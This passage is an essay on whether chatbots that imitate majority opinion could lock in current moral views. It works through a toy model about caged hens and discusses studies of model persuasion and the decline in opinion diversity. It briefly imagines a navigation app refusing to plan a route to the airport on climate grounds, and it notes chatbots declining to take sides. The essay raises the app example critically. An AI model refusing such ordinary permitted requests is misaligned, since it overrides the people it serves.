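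Whether this holds back moral change depends on a few quantities, which a toy calculation can separate. Suppose 30% of people think it is wrong to keep hens in small cages. Each year, arguments and documentaries persuade a share a of those who don't yet agree. Everyone also consults a chatbot that always gives the majority's answer, and each year it wins back a share b of those who object to cages. If h is the share of objectors, then as long as they are a minority,

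$$h_{\text{next year}}=h+a(1-h)-bh$$

The share settles where the gains and losses balance, at a/(a + b). With a = 10% and b = 5%, that would be 67%, so the objectors become a majority in the fifth year, and the next chatbot's answers reflect their view. Without the chatbot, they would have become a majority in the fourth year. But with b = 15%, the share levels off at 40%. Even if the developer retrains the chatbot on fresh data every year, its answers will still defend cages, because its influence keeps the objectors in the minority.

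So in this model, lock-in requires the chatbot to win people back to the old view faster than arguments win them over to the new one. It also depends on the chatbot always giving the majority view. If it instead gave each opinion as often as people hold it, and were equally persuasive in both directions, it would convert as many people to the new view as to the old one, and opinion would change as fast as it would without a chatbot. It would still tell some users that cages are fine, but without slowing reform. Always choosing the most likely answer, the rule that removes random mistakes in chess, can hold reform back indefinitely.

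Real chatbots fall between these cases. Preference training often concentrates their answers on one view, as Santurkar and colleagues found with opinion surveys, though that view may not be the majority's. Chatbots may also decline to take a side on contested questions, as GPT-5.5 did in almost a third of the trial answers. Such a reply doesn't persuade anyone either way, but people who turn to a chatbot instead of a documentary may never encounter the argument that would have changed their minds. In the calculation, that would lower a instead of raising b.

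### What researchers have measured

Some evidence shows that models can change people's opinions. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which people wrote short texts with suggestions from an opinionated model and afterwards expressed views closer to the model's. Yakura and colleagues' results are more reassuring. They randomly assigned 240 people to a session of about 20 minutes with talkie or GPT-5.5, and asked before and after how much people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale in the talkie group and barely changed in the GPT-5.5 group. The session with talkie therefore changed people's beliefs about the past, but they were hardly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say that they had reconsidered their own values.

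Contact with an old outlook may even help moral reform. One participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking," which summarizes Williams's historical argument. Talking to an imitator of outdated values prompted her to question current ones, mainly because she could see that the imitator's values were outdated. Users have no such cue when a chatbot repeats the prejudices of their own time. The researchers measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows how long any of these effects last.

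*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu, who also led the work on ProgressGym, with Zhonghao He and two other colleagues, is the most direct attempt to study the whole loop. They described the loop mathematically, simulated it with language models in place of people, and examined records of how people had used OpenAI's GPT models. In those records, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

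That fits the hypothesis, but other explanations fit too. A new version attracts new users and new uses. If many people start asking a chatbot to fix their code, the conversations will become more alike without any change in what anyone believes. The records also cover only people's conversations with chatbots, so they can't show whether what those people said to each other became more alike. Even a drop in the variety of topics wouldn't mean that a society had lost its ability to notice a moral mistake. The simulations show that lock-in can happen under their assumptions, and, as with the hens, much depends on how far people trust the model compared with their other sources.

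In *Machine Morality, Moral Progress, and the Looming Environmental Disaster*, Ben Kenward and Thomas Sinclair (2021) draw on research in psychology to argue that machines which encode today's moral consensus risk reinforcing it. They are especially concerned about climate change, where they think prevailing norms are inadequate and there is little time to improve them. But they think encoding more progressive norms could also inhibit progress. One can imagine a navigation app that refused to plan a route to the airport. Its users would probably switch to another app, and some would become more hostile to climate action. People who disagreed about which norms were progressive would also have good reason to object to a developer deciding for them.

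### Retraining on new text

Imitation has one advantage over fixed rules because the behavior it copies changes over time. If engineers had written the moral views of 1930 into a machine as commands, somebody would have had to notice and remove each bad one, whereas a model that imitates people needs only new text. The contrast between talkie's answers and GPT-5.5's suggests how much the results of the same basic method can change over a century, even if post-training accounts for part of the difference.

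The adjustment can be slow, because developers usually add new writing to the old instead of replacing it. Suppose 60% of this year's writers condemn the cages, only 20% of earlier writers did, and this year's text makes up a tenth of the collection. Then only 24% of the collection condemns them. A good model can reflect current views more closely than that figure suggests. It can learn from dates and other clues in the text that opinion has shifted, so a prompt that is plainly from this year should bring out this year's mixture of views. A developer can also give recent text more weight, which makes the model respond faster to both moral improvements and passing fashions.

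Retraining also relies on people to change first. If people keep arguing, noticing contradictions and publishing their conclusions, a model trained to imitate them will reflect the changes after a delay. If they start leaving that work to the model, it will have less new human thinking to learn from. A developer could partly protect the supply of human thinking by recording which text people wrote without a model's help, but text that people write unaided can still contain opinions they picked up from a chatbot.

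Finally, somebody has to replace the old model. When a judge retires, her successor usually belongs to a younger generation and has picked up some of its values, even if nobody planned it. A program that recommends sentences has no retirement date to prompt its replacement. Lawyers may have built years of appeals around its recommendations, and a court with a tight budget may keep running it long after its developer has stopped working on it. Following Williams's advice to stay flexible would mean setting aside money for a replacement when the court first buys the program, before anyone can say which of its judgments will turn out to be wrong.
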